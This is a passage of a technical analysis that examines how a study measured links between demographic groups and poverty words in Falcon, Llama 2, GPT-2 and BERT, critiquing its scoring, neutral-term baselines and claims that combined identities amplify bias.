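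The coherence scores are even stronger evidence. Falcon's score of 0.998 means that relevant words such as "wealthy" score about 500 times as high as irrelevant ones such as "apple". For that ratio to remain after a twelfth root, relevant words would have to be about $10^{32}$ times as probable, or nearly $10^{19}$ times even in a seven-token sentence. No plausible model would assign "apple" such a low relative probability. Unless the researchers computed coherence from different scores, they most likely divided by length, or did something else that left the ratios largely intact. In that case the normalisation barely affected the PAR. Dividing by length would have no effect when two status words have the same number of tokens, and would lower a 14-token sentence's score by only 14 percent relative to a 12-token one.

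### Why BERT and Falcon are not on the same scale

In principle, PARs from BERT and Falcon could both measure the poverty words' share of the 18 status words' total probability, given the text on both sides. The published values don't measure the same quantity, because Falcon's are computed from complete sentences and BERT's from a single masked position. Falcon's values include every token of each status word, with an unclear adjustment for length. BERT's single position cannot hold "well-off" or "low-paid", and the study reports no length adjustment for its values.

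BERT's results also look oddly even for ordinary word probabilities. Dividing its EquiLexi Score for gender terms, 0.717, by its coherence score, 0.816, suggests that the less probable side gets about 44 percent in an average sentence, compared with about 20 percent for Falcon. To get that figure, BERT would have to be close to balanced in nearly all of the 843 templates, even though some contain "never" or "rarely" and others imply that the group is rich. Its overall coherence score of 0.877 is just as strange for a model trained to fill gaps, because it means that words like "apple" get 12 percent of the score on average.

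BERT's small differences between groups may reflect low bias, which Arzaghi and colleagues suspect comes from the model's weaker ability. But an unreported scoring step, such as averaging over word pieces, could also shrink the differences. The raw probabilities at the masked position would show which explanation is right. Until someone publishes them, a difference of 0.02 between two groups in BERT may stand for a larger or smaller preference than the same difference in Falcon. Comparing which groups rank highest within each model is therefore safer than comparing the size of the gaps across models.

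### Asking which group is poor

The version of the PAR in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* runs in the opposite direction, with a sign of poverty in the question ("Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?") and the group as the answer. Arzaghi and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the options "women" and "men" along with the question, and divided the next-token probability of each answer by the total for both. For a question $x$,

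$$\hat{P}(\text{women}\mid x)=\frac{P(\text{women}\mid x)}{P(\text{women}\mid x)+P(\text{men}\mid x)}$$

If a model gives "women" a probability of 0.3 and "men" 0.1, the candidate-normalised probability of "women" is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The calculation ignores the remaining 0.6, which the model gave to other answers. This procedure mostly avoids the problem of words being split into several tokens, because "women" and "men" are common enough to be single tokens.

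It does bring in how common the group words are. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one group over another, given a sign of poverty, are

$$\frac{P(\text{women}\mid\text{poor})}{P(\text{men}\mid\text{poor})}=\frac{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{women})}{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{men})}\times\frac{P(\text{women})}{P(\text{men})}$$

The first factor on the right compares how strongly each group suggests poverty. The second compares how probable the group words are before any mention of money. If a model assigns "men" a much higher probability in general, "men" can be the more likely answer even though "women" makes "poor" more probable.

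Suppose that a template has gaps for both the group and the status word, and that a model gives "women" a probability of 0.01 in the group's place and "men" 0.04. After "women", "poor" has a probability of 0.02 and "rich" 0.01. After "men", it is the other way round. Multiplying gives the probability of each combination:

| | "poor" | "rich" | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women" | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.67 |
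| "men" | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.33 |
| Share of "women" | 0.33 | 0.11 | |

Reading across the rows gives the original test, in which women have twice the PAR of men. Reading down the "poor" column gives the reversed test, in which the model predicts "men" as the poor group two times out of three. Both results come from the same four probabilities, and they conflict only because "men" is four times as common as "women". The difference in frequency would be far greater between "Christian people" and "Shintoist people". Nangia and colleagues took the group as given in CrowS-Pairs for the same reason.

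A second question about wealth would remove the conflict. In the table, the share of "women" rises from 0.11 for "rich" to 0.33 for "poor", so poverty does point towards women. The two directions agree exactly if we compare odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{women})/P(\text{rich}\mid\text{women})}{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{men})/P(\text{rich}\mid\text{men})}=\frac{P(\text{women}\mid\text{poor})/P(\text{men}\mid\text{poor})}{P(\text{women}\mid\text{rich})/P(\text{men}\mid\text{rich})}$$

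Both sides equal 4 here because the general probability of each group word cancels. Comparing a group with a neutral term such as "they" likewise cancels the general probability of the status words, which corrects for those that are common in general.

This equality holds when both directions use the same sentence and the same underlying probabilities. A template about how people see women and a question about who struggles to repay a loan are different texts, and a model may respond to them differently for reasons unrelated to word frequency. Listing the two answers in the question probably also reduces the advantage of the more common word, since both words then appear in the context.

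## What do neutral terms such as "they" and "these people" control for?

Poverty words may be more probable than wealth words whoever the sentence is about, so a PAR of 0.6 for "women" does not by itself show that a model links women to poverty. Arzaghi and colleagues put neutral terms such as "they" and "these people" into the same templates. The resulting neutral level estimates the PAR that the word lists and sentences produce when no group is named.

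### Why 0.5 is a poor zero point

A PAR of 0.5 would be a natural baseline if the two word lists were equally common in ordinary text, but nobody matched them for frequency. Suppose a model's PAR for "they" is 0.6, with 0.012 on the poverty words and 0.008 on the wealth words. If the researchers had also listed "comfortable" as a wealth word, and the model gave it 0.004, the PAR would be exactly 0.5 and the model would count as ideal instead of biased. The wording of the templates also shifts the PAR for every group.

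Other tests have the same problem. *RBCorr* (2026) measures how strongly language models favour one answer word, such as "Yes", over another regardless of the question. Each answer is correct equally often in its question sets, so a model without such a preference should give the answers equal log probabilities on average. *RBCorr* uses any deviation as a correction term. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) estimates a similar baseline for survey answers. On a question about the importance of religion, its correction roughly halved the probability that Google's PaLM gave to "very important". That correction also replaces the model's baseline with one from human survey data, so the corrected answers agree with people partly by design. Using the neutral level doesn't require assuming that human answers are the right ones.

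The neutral level is 0.596 for Falcon, 0.602 for Llama 2, 0.598 for GPT-2 and 0.457 for BERT. One appendix table gives BERT's as 0.557, but the same table lists a term at 0.457 as close to neutral, so 0.557 is probably a misprint. The three autoregressive models differ greatly in size and training text, yet their neutral levels are within 0.006 of each other. This suggests that the shared word lists, templates and scoring method largely determine the level.

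The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. Falcon's average PAR for male terms is 0.527, which is above 0.5 and so suggests a slight lean towards poverty in sentences about men. But 0.527 is below the neutral-term baseline of 0.596, so naming men makes the poverty words less probable relative to the wealth words. The neutral-term baseline is better for questions about groups because it isolates the effect of naming the group.

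The EquiLexi Score keeps 0.5 as its ideal, but Falcon and Llama 2 score below that even with neutral terms, which name no group. Falcon scores 0.396 with neutral terms and 0.400 with gender terms, while Llama 2 scores 0.413 with both. Because the scores barely differ, they are poor evidence of bias against any particular group.

### Measuring the distance from neutral

The simplest way to use the neutral level is to subtract it from a group's PAR. In Falcon, "woman" has a PAR of 0.799, which is 0.203 above neutral, and "man" has a PAR of 0.465, which is 0.131 below neutral.

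Raw differences are hard to compare because the PAR cannot go above 1 or below 0. A PAR of 0.596 can rise by at most 0.404 but fall by up to 0.596. Equal differences also reflect unequal changes in the underlying probabilities. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the odds of a poverty word over a wealth word 1.5 times as high, while moving from 0.85 to 0.95 makes them 3.4 times as high.

Log-odds avoid both problems. For a target term $t$ and a neutral term $n$, the shift is

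$$\Delta(t)=\ln\frac{\mathrm{PAR}(t)}{1-\mathrm{PAR}(t)}-\ln\frac{\mathrm{PAR}(n)}{1-\mathrm{PAR}(n)}$$

Naming the group multiplies the odds by $e$ raised to the power of the shift, so a shift of 0 leaves the odds unchanged.

| Target term in Falcon | PAR | Raw difference | Log-odds shift | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 0.799 | +0.203 | +0.99 | 2.7 |
| Male terms (average) | 0.527 | −0.069 | −0.28 | 0.76 |
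| "man" | 0.465 | −0.131 | −0.53 | 0.59 |
| "White" | 0.234 | −0.362 | −1.57 | 0.21 |

The gap between "woman" and "man" is about 33 percentage points, though Arzaghi and colleagues describe it as a 34 percent higher likelihood of poverty-related terms. The odds of a poverty-related term are 4.6 times as high for "woman" as for "man".

The neutral level cancels when we subtract one shift from the other, so it does not affect this comparison between two groups. It also does not change the ranking of groups within a model, because it moves them all by the same amount. It matters only for claims about a single group, such as whether a model links men to wealth or just links them to poverty less strongly than it does women.

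Shifts calculated from published averages are approximate. Suppose the neutral PAR is 0.9 in one template and 0.3 in another, and naming a group adds exactly 1 to the log-odds in both. The group's PARs are then 0.96 and 0.54. The neutral PARs average 0.6 and the group's average 0.75, which gives a shift of only 0.69. The published PARs average over templates that seem to differ at least this much, so the shifts in the table probably understate the typical effect within a template. Calculating the shift in each template and then averaging would be better.

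### Correcting for a baseline in other tests

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, introduced a similar correction for BERT. Their test predicts the group from the attribute, the reverse of the PAR. To find out whether BERT links programmers to men, they take the probability of "he" in "[blank] is a programmer" and call it $p_{tgt}$. They then blank out "programmer" as well and take the probability of "he" again, which they call $p_{prior}$. The association is

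$$\log\frac{p_{tgt}}{p_{prior}}$$

The bias score is this value for "he" minus the same value for "she". Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2 in the sentence about a programmer, but 0.5 and 0.1 when both gaps are blank. Mentioning a programmer doubles the probability of "she" but raises that of "he" by only a fifth. The score is therefore ln 1.2 − ln 2 = −0.51, which indicates an association with women even though "he" is more likely in both sentences.

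The log-odds shift of the PAR has the same structure. For a single template, we can rearrange it as

$$\Delta(t)=\ln\frac{P(\text{poor}\mid t)}{P(\text{poor}\mid n)}-\ln\frac{P(\text{rich}\mid t)}{P(\text{rich}\mid n)}$$

Poverty and wealth words take the place of "he" and "she", and the neutral term takes the place of the second blank.

Kurita and colleagues' score found statistically significant associations in BERT on each of five standard tests of human associations, while the older cosine-based method found none. But a blank is not necessarily neutral either. After the correction, 80.0 percent of 234 positive traits and 78.9 percent of 292 negative traits were still more strongly associated with "he" than with "she". Since both kinds of trait favour "he" so heavily, the score may reflect some remaining general preference for "he" rather than more than 400 separate stereotypes. Bartl,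 Nissim and Gatt (2020) applied the same correction to professions in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* and described the masked sentences only as "potentially neutral settings".

*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) restricts the method to masked models because autoregressive models have no blank to fill. Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, adapted the method by using a neutral word instead of a blank. To test whether models associate objects with the right rooms, they gave GPT models unfinished sentences such as "In the kitchen is usually a ..." and compared the prediction with the one after a neutral equivalent of "kitchen". They then checked the scores against a dataset of real indoor scenes.

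For GPT-J, the largest model, the correction raised the correlation with the real scenes from 0.32 to 0.42 when the model predicted objects from rooms, but lowered it from 0.56 to 0.41 when the model predicted rooms from objects. The neutral word may have little to do with this drop. The correlation for "bathroom" alone fell from 0.66 to 0.48, even though the baseline probability of "bathroom" is the same whichever object the sentence mentions, so dividing by it cannot reorder the objects. The logarithm, which the corrected score also applies, is the more likely cause. Predicting objects is the fairer test because "toilet" and "towel rod" differ greatly in how common they are, and the correction helped on this test in all three GPT models.

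### The 17 neutral terms

Arzaghi and colleagues define the neutral level using "people" as an example, but the 17 terms in their appendix do not include "people" on its own. The list consists of "they" and 16 phrases that combine "these" or "those" with "people", "individuals", "groups", "populations", "communities", "citizens", "inhabitants" or "targets".

"People" would have matched the group terms more closely than "these people". "Women are often seen as poor" and "people are often seen as poor" are both general claims, whereas "these people are often seen as poor" refers to particular people already mentioned in the text, and the templates do not mention anyone. The model's prediction therefore depends on whom writers usually mean by "these people". If they use the phrase more for groups in difficulty than for bankers, the neutral level is too high, and some groups will seem associated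 with wealth only because they are compared with people in difficulty.

Several templates also don't fit the terms grammatically. "They" produces "the financial status of they" and "all they are often seen as". Templates with "some of" work for "these people" but not for "women", which produces "some of women". In the singular templates, "they is" is ungrammatical, while "man is often seen as" is grammatical but refers to humanity as a whole. The published template has no article before the target term, so unless the researchers added one, the PAR for "man" may partly measure associations with humanity rather than with men.

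Kurita and colleagues also found that many of their original target words made the sentences ungrammatical and therefore improbable, so they switched to common words such as "he" and "she". This problem affects the PAR less because the PAR takes the target term as given, and a penalty that applies equally to "poor" and "rich" cancels. Even so, a model's predictions after an ungrammatical opening don't reliably indicate its predictions after a grammatical one.

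Some of the nouns have associations of their own. "Populations" and "communities" often appear in writing about public health and deprivation, next to words like "vulnerable" and "underserved". "These targets" usually suggests sales goals or military objectives rather than people, and such targets are more likely to be described as "unsuccessful" than "needy". The phrase may be left over from the placeholder "[TARGET]". A few odd terms can shift the neutral level. If 15 of the terms had a PAR of 0.55 and the two "targets" phrases had 0.9, the neutral level would be 0.59 instead of 0.55. That 0.04 difference is larger than GPT-2's gap between female and male terms, which is 0.034.

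A neutral word does not always score between the groups it is supposed to represent. In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021) had eight GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models continue phrases such as "A Muslim woman", and scored how positive the resulting sentences were. Phrases with "person" averaged 0.32, above both "woman" at 0.26 and "man" at 0.22. Phrases that named no religion scored 0.23, lower than those for every religion except Islam. Against this baseline, the models would seem to favour Hindus, Christians and Jews, but the difference may arise because adding almost any adjective to "person" leads to a different kind of text. The PAR has the same weakness, because "Muslim people" differs from "these people" both in naming Muslims and in having an adjective.

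### Who are "people"?

Linguists call a word or category marked when speakers mention it explicitly, and unmarked when it is the default that they leave out. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) traces the use of this idea for social groups to a 1982 paper by Linda Waugh. Waugh observed that masculinity tends to be the default gender, and that texts from the United States usually mention race only when a person is not White. If language models learn this habit, "these people" may implicitly stand for White people or men. The default group would then appear unbiased because it is the standard, and every other group would appear to deviate from it.

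Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested the gender half of this claim with word embeddings from 630 billion words of web text. They compared 30 words for people with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The full list in the paper's supplement includes "they", "people", "individuals" and "group", which overlap with the PAR's neutral terms. The words for people had an average cosine similarity of 0.16 with the words for men and 0.14 with the words for women, a medium-sized difference by the usual standards in psychology (d = 0.47). The difference persisted with another set of embeddings, with biomedical text, and after they removed words such as "he" and "man" that can refer to anyone.

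*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) found a much larger effect in a small model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Given "A person prepared a meal", the model put the probability that "He prepared a meal" follows at 0.929, but only 0.238 for "She prepared a meal". Neither sentence follows, since a person can be of any gender.

In Falcon and Llama 2, there is little sign that the PAR's neutral terms behave like male terms. Falcon's female terms average 0.677 and its male terms 0.527, so a mixture of the two would need to be 54 percent male to match the neutral level of 0.596. For Llama 2 the figure is 49 percent. Both are close to an even split. The calculation does not work for the other two models, because GPT-2's neutral level is above both its female and male averages and BERT's is slightly below both. Arzaghi and colleagues write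 that the neutral terms "consistently" fall between female and male terms, but their figures support this only for Falcon and Llama 2.

Evidence for a White default comes mostly from chat models that had to invent or imitate someone. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models created fictional people from answers to a personality test that did not mention race. Llama 3.1 made 99 percent of them White, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 35 percent of them Asian. The Llama models created mostly men, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 created mostly women. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025), models' responses without a stated identity were closest to their responses for people described as Caucasian, middle-aged, native-born and not disabled. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) could not identify a clear default person when GPT-4o and Claude labelled texts, and stating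 an identity changed their labels only slightly.

In Falcon, "these people" does not seem to simply mean White people, because the PAR for "White" is 0.234 and the neutral level is 0.596. Naming White people therefore cuts the odds of a poverty word by almost four fifths. Llama 2 has a similar gap, with 0.270 for "White" against 0.602. In GPT-2, the two values are nearly equal (0.592 for "White" and 0.598 for the neutral level), as they would be if "these people" meant White people. But GPT-2's PARs for different races are all fairly close together, so this is weak evidence.

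The gap in Falcon shows that "these people" and "White people" are not equivalent in that model, but the model may still have a White default. Writers who say "White people" are often discussing race, and may well be contrasting White wealth with Black poverty. A text about a White nurse or farmer usually doesn't mention race. "White people" could therefore be much more strongly associated with wealth than the typical White person whose race goes unmentioned.

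*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found a similar distinction in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. For photos of White faces, CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than "a photo of a white person" in 51, 54 and 33 percent of cases across three datasets. For Black and Asian faces, it generally scored the caption that named the race higher. "A person" thus fits White faces better than it fits others, even though it doesn't mean the same as "a white person".

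First names offer a partial check because they can suggest race without stating it. In Falcon, White names have an average PAR of about 0.44, much closer to neutral than the label "White" is. This supports the view that the label itself adds an association with wealth. But non-White names average about 0.50, which is even closer to neutral, so the names do not support a White default. The comparison is also rough, since a name refers to one person and "these people" to several.

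### What a better control would need

A better control would match the grammar of each target term. "People" could be the control for "women" and "men", and "a person" for their singular forms. For terms like "Muslim people", the tester could use adjectives with no obvious link to money, as in "left-handed people" or "brown-eyed people". This would separate the effect of naming Muslims from the effect of adding an adjective. No single adjective is certain to be neutral, but a few dozen unrelated ones are unlikely to share the same association with poverty. A better control would also leave out "these targets" and "those targets".

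Another option is to compare groups with each other instead of with neutral words. Cheng and colleagues use explicit reference groups. For example, they look for words that distinguish descriptions of Asian women from descriptions of White people and from descriptions of men. This makes the standard explicit, but it cannot show whether the reference group is the one with unusual associations. Comparing each group with the average of its category avoids choosing a reference group, but the result depends on which terms are in the category. The PAR's gender terms are evenly divided between male and female, while only one of its eight race terms is "White people", so the average for race mostly reflects the other seven.

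The spread among neutral terms is as important as their average, whichever terms a tester uses. Arzaghi and colleagues report one neutral level per model, so readers cannot tell whether the 17 terms have similar PARs. If Falcon's neutral terms all had PARs between 0.58 and 0.61, its 0.527 for male terms would be clearly below neutral. If they ranged from 0.50 for "they" to 0.70 for "those communities", 0.527 would be within the range of terms that name no group, and there would be no basis for saying that Falcon links men to wealth. Its 0.234 for "White" would still be far below that range.

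## Which groups do the models link to poverty or wealth?

In 2024, Arzaghi and colleagues found that Falcon and Llama 2 lean much further towards poverty words for Indigenous, Latino and Black people, women, Muslims and divorced people than for White people, men, Jews and married people. GPT-2 shows smaller differences, and BERT shows almost none.

BERT dates from 2018, GPT-2 from 2019, and the other two models from 2023. Their results are a poor guide to current models, which differ widely on the related question of how they treat people of different classes. Kumar and colleagues measured rates of biased answers from 0.42 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75 percent for Mistral Small.

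The table gives the terms with the highest and lowest PAR in each category. The last column was calculated for this report from the published PARs. It divides the highest term's odds of a poverty word rather than a wealth word by the lowest term's odds.

| Category | Model | Highest PAR | Lowest PAR | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Falcon | "woman" 0.799 | "man" 0.465 | 4.6 |
| | Llama 2 | "woman" 0.765 | "man" 0.434 | 4.2 |
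| | GPT-2 | "girl" 0.641 | "granddaughter" 0.460 | 2.1 |
| | BERT | "man" 0.471 | "mother" 0.455 | 1.07 |
| Marital status | Falcon | "Divorced" 0.757 | "Married" 0.349 | 5.8 |
| | Llama 2 | "Divorced" 0.765 | "Married" 0.376 | 5.4 |
| | GPT-2 | "Divorced" 0.668 | "Married" 0.573 | 1.5 |
| | BERT | "Married" 0.466 | "Widowed" 0.462 | 1.02 |
| Race | Falcon | "Indigenous" 0.825 | "White" 0.234 | 15 |
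| | Llama 2 | "Latino" 0.861 | "White" 0.270 | 17 |
| | GPT-2 | "Mixed-race" 0.674 | "White" 0.592 | 1.4 |
| | BERT | "Indigenous" 0.463 | "Latino" 0.451 | 1.05 |
| Religion | Falcon | "Muslim" 0.720 | "Jewish" 0.415 | 3.6 |
| | Llama 2 | "Muslim" 0.742 | "Jewish" 0.433 | 3.8 |
| | GPT-2 | "Hindu" 0.662 | "Taoist" 0.559 | 1.5 |
| | BERT | "Muslim" 0.466 | "Jewish" 0.462 | 1.02 |

Falcon and Llama 2 come from different developers, yet they have the same highest and lowest terms for gender, marital status and religion, and the same lowest term for race. The ordering is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model.

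### Race, marital status and religion

In Falcon and Llama 2, the largest gaps are between racial groups. Naming Asian people shifts Falcon's prediction towards wealth, though much less than naming White people does. Falcon's PAR for "Asian" is 0.493, well below its neutral level of 0.596.

It is unclear which race has the highest PAR in Llama 2. Arzaghi and colleagues report 0.861 for "Latino" in the main results, and an appendix table implies 0.843 for "Indigenous", but the caption of their chart on race ranks "Indigenous" first. One of these must be wrong. The mistake has little effect on the overall results because both values are far above the 0.270 for "White".

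Of the six marital statuses, only "Married" has a PAR below neutral in Falcon, and it is far below. The PARs are 0.757 for "Divorced", 0.735 for "Separated", 0.705 for "Widowed", about 0.676 for "Single", 0.618 for "Common-law" and 0.349 for "Married". We calculated some of these values because the study publishes them only as differences from the PARs of combined terms. Common-law couples also share a household, so Falcon seems to associate wealth with the word "married" more than with living as a couple.

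Arzaghi and colleagues write that the neutral level separates "Married" from the other statuses in all three autoregressive models. But in GPT-2, the same method gives "Widowed" a value of 0.578, which is below the neutral level of 0.598 and almost the same as the value for "Married", 0.573.

Falcon's average for the eight religions is 0.599, almost equal to its neutral level, but "Muslim" is 0.124 above neutral and "Jewish" is 0.181 below it. Arzaghi and colleagues warn against reading the average as a lack of bias.

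GPT-2 does not lean towards poverty overall compared with the neutral level, although the researchers write that all the models do. Its overall average is 0.5625, against a neutral level of 0.598. BERT's average is only 0.001 above neutral. Falcon and Llama 2 do lean towards poverty overall, but their averages depend on which groups the researchers chose to include.

### Gender

| Model | Neutral level | Female terms | Male terms | Odds ratio, female to male |
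|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.596 | 0.677 | 0.527 | 1.88 |
| Llama 2 | 0.602 | 0.672 | 0.528 | 1.83 |
| GPT-2 | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.550 | 1.15 |
| BERT | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.464 | 0.99 |

In GPT-2, where both averages are below neutral, naming either gender shifts the prediction towards wealth, and naming men shifts it further.

The gap between "woman" and "man" is much wider than the gap between the averages for female and male terms, which also cover terms such as "your daughters" and "your nephews". In Falcon, the poverty words' share is 72 percent higher for "woman" (0.799) than for "man" (0.465).

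In GPT-2, the terms with the highest and lowest PARs, "girl" and "granddaughter", are both female. Their PARs differ by 0.181, more than five times the gap between the female and male averages. The plural term for "granddaughter" is "your granddaughters", and the word "your" may affect the result, because a writer who addresses readers about their grandchildren may well be discussing savings or inheritance.

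### Why does BERT show so little difference?

In BERT, every term for a single group has a PAR between 0.451 and 0.471. Some of the usual orderings are reversed, with "man" above "mother" and "Married" above "Widowed", but the differences are so small that the reversals probably mean nothing.

Arzaghi and colleagues suggest that BERT may show less bias because its training data is cleaner. BERT's data came from books and Wikipedia, while GPT-2's came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Another possible explanation is that BERT is worse at choosing suitable words, as its coherence score of 0.877 suggests. They also suspect that Falcon and Llama 2 show more bias because of an "instruction-based" design that improves their reasoning.

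Results from CrowS-Pairs suggest that clean data is not the full explanation. Nangia and colleagues tested BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. ALBERT is a masked model trained on the same two sources as BERT, while RoBERTa's training data also included web pages linked from Reddit. A score of 50 means a model has no preference for stereotypes.

| Model | Training data | All pairs | Socioeconomic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
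| BERT | Wikipedia and books | 60.5 | 59.9 |
| ALBERT | Wikipedia and books | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| RoBERTa | The same, plus web text | 64.1 | 68.6 |

Training on books and Wikipedia does not prevent a model from learning stereotypes. ALBERT was trained on this data and has the highest overall score, whereas a model that had learned no stereotypes would score close to 50. The comparison with BERT is imperfect, because the two models differ in more than ability, and because the socioeconomic pairs test stereotypes about poor people rather than links between other groups and poverty.

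Weaker ability is a better-supported explanation. BERT was the smallest of the three models and the worst at most practical tasks. In StereoSet, Nadeem and colleagues found that models that were better at choosing meaningful words also tended to prefer stereotypes more often. Across three increasing sizes of GPT-2, the language modelling score rose from 83.6 to 85.9 to 88.3, and the stereotype score rose from 56.4 to 58.2 to 60.1.

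BERT's weaker ability still seems too small an effect to explain its flat PARs. BERT was only slightly less biased than the smallest GPT-2 on StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank task, with a stereotype score of 57.5 against 60.4, and it was more biased when choosing a follow-up sentence, at 59.0 against 52.3. But PARs for race terms span 0.012 in BERT and 0.082 in GPT-2, almost seven times as much. The two models are also similar in size, with 110 million and 124 million parameters.

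To test the idea about reasoning, Arzaghi and colleagues gave the models openings such as "White people are often rich and black people are often poor, because". Llama 2 continued with education and wealth statistics, Falcon gave skin colour as the reason, GPT-2 wandered off topic, and BERT repeated the word "and". They take these preliminary results as support for their hypothesis. But the opening already states the stereotype, so the test shows how well a model can continue a sentence, not whether it would make the link itself. BERT was bound to fail because it isn't designed to continue text. The researchers also describe Falcon as "instruction-based", which is doubtful because the version they cite is the pretrained model.

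None of these explanations accounts for how little BERT's PARs vary, given that other tests find clear stereotypes in the same model. The scoring procedure may well be the cause, especially as the study does not explain how it handled status words that BERT splits into pieces. Running ALBERT on the same templates would help narrow down the cause. If its PARs were also flat, the procedure or the training data would probably be responsible, rather than BERT's limited ability.

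### Do combined identities amplify the bias?

Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that "intersectionality amplifies biases in LLMs", where intersectionality means belonging to several groups at once, as a divorced Indigenous mother does. Their main evidence is that the most extreme PARs are for terms that combine groups: 0.885 for "divorced Indigenous mother" in Llama 2 and 0.208 for "White man" in Falcon.

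"Amplify" could mean that a combined term is more extreme than each of its parts or, more strongly, that it is more extreme than we would expect from the parts' separate effects. If "woman" and "Indigenous" each shift the prediction towards poverty, "Indigenous woman" should have a higher PAR than either term alone, even if the two identities do not interact.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM GerryMandering* that a common test for interaction between identities can mistake their separate effects for an interaction. They generated 150 artificial datasets in which identities had separate effects but no interaction, and tested 738 pairs of identities in each. The common test, which flags a pair if it is further from the average than each identity alone, wrongly flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset. An additive test, which compares the pair with the sum of the separate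 effects, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. They then had 13 open models rate the personality and mood of 10,000 fictional Indian people. The common test flagged 7.1 percent of pairs and the additive test flagged 3.0 percent, and the pairs they flagged were mostly different.

#### An additive test of the published PARs

We can apply the same idea to the PAR with log-odds. Arzaghi and colleagues did not run this test, so the predictions below are additional calculations from their published figures. Without any interaction, each identity would shift the log-odds by the same amount whether it appeared alone or in combination. For two identities $A$ and $B$ and the neutral level $n$, this gives

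$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{PAR}(AB)}{1-\mathrm{PAR}(AB)}=\ln\frac{\mathrm{PAR}(A)}{1-\mathrm{PAR}(A)}+\ln\frac{\mathrm{PAR}(B)}{1-\mathrm{PAR}(B)}-\ln\frac{\mathrm{PAR}(n)}{1-\mathrm{PAR}(n)}$$

The neutral level is subtracted once because both other terms already include it. In Falcon, the odds of a poverty word are 4.71 for "Indigenous", 3.98 for "woman" and 1.48 for neutral terms. The predicted odds for "Indigenous woman" are 4.71 × 3.98 / 1.48 = 12.7, which corresponds to a PAR of 0.93. The published value is 0.826, nearly identical to the value for "Indigenous" alone.

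| Combined term | Model | PARs of the parts | Predicted | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Indigenous woman" | Falcon | 0.825, 0.799 | 0.93 | 0.826 |
| "Indigenous woman" | Llama 2 | 0.843, 0.765 | 0.92 | 0.822 |
| "White man" | Falcon | 0.234, 0.465 | 0.15 | 0.208 |
| "White man" | Llama 2 | 0.270, 0.434 | 0.16 | 0.292 |
| "Widowed Indigenous woman" | Falcon | 0.705, 0.825, 0.799 | 0.95 | 0.867 |
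| "Divorced Indigenous mother" | Llama 2 | 0.765, 0.843, 0.730 | 0.95 | 0.885 |
| "Married White man" | Llama 2 | 0.376, 0.270, 0.434 | 0.07 | 0.384 |
| "Married Arab girl" | Llama 2 | 0.376, 0.678, 0.741 | 0.61 | 0.603 |
| "Divorced Indigenous girl" | GPT-2 | 0.668, 0.665, 0.641 | 0.76 | 0.760 |
| "Widowed White son" | GPT-2 | 0.578, 0.592, 0.513 | 0.49 | 0.479 |
| "Divorced White granddaughter" | GPT-2 | 0.668, 0.592, 0.460 | 0.53 | 0.598 |

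In Falcon and Llama 2, combinations whose terms all lean toward poverty, or all toward wealth, are less extreme than predicted. In Llama 2, "Indigenous woman" has a lower ratio than "Indigenous" alone, and "married White man" has a higher ratio than either "Married" or "White", which is the opposite of amplification. The prediction is much more accurate for "married Arab girl", whose terms lean in different directions, and for two of the three combinations in GPT-2.

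The study's own example of amplification has the same problem. In Falcon, adding "widowed" to "man" raises the PAR by 0.12, and adding "Indigenous" raises it by 0.21. Adding both raises it by 0.27, which is less than the sum of 0.33.

Averaging over templates could explain part of the shortfall. If one template in ten implies wealth so strongly that its PAR is close to 0 for every group, the average cannot rise much above 0.9. Applying the additive rule to the other nine templates would lower the prediction for "Indigenous woman" in Falcon from 0.93 to 0.88, which is still above the published 0.826. This ceiling also cannot explain why adding "woman" lowers the PAR in Llama 2.

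#### What the averages show

The combinations in the table are mostly ones that the paper singled out as extreme, so averages across all 128 combinations of race and gender are a better test. Arzaghi and colleagues divide these combinations into four groups and report the average PAR for each. In Falcon, it is 0.341 for White men, 0.404 for White women, 0.603 for other men and 0.677 for other women. These averages and those for single terms give the following odds ratios.

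| Comparison | Falcon | Llama 2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female to male, no race named | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.15 |
| Female to male, White | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| Female to male, other races | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| Other races to White, no gender named | 6.7 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Other races to White, men | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Other races to White, women | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

When both race and gender are named, their effects come close to adding up on average. The gender gap is only slightly larger for the other races than for White people in Falcon and Llama 2, and it is slightly smaller in GPT-2. If being a woman and belonging to a race other than White amplified each other, the gap would be much larger for the other races.

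In Falcon and Llama 2, the gender gap is much smaller when the sentence also names a race, and the race gap is less than half as large when the sentence also names a gender.

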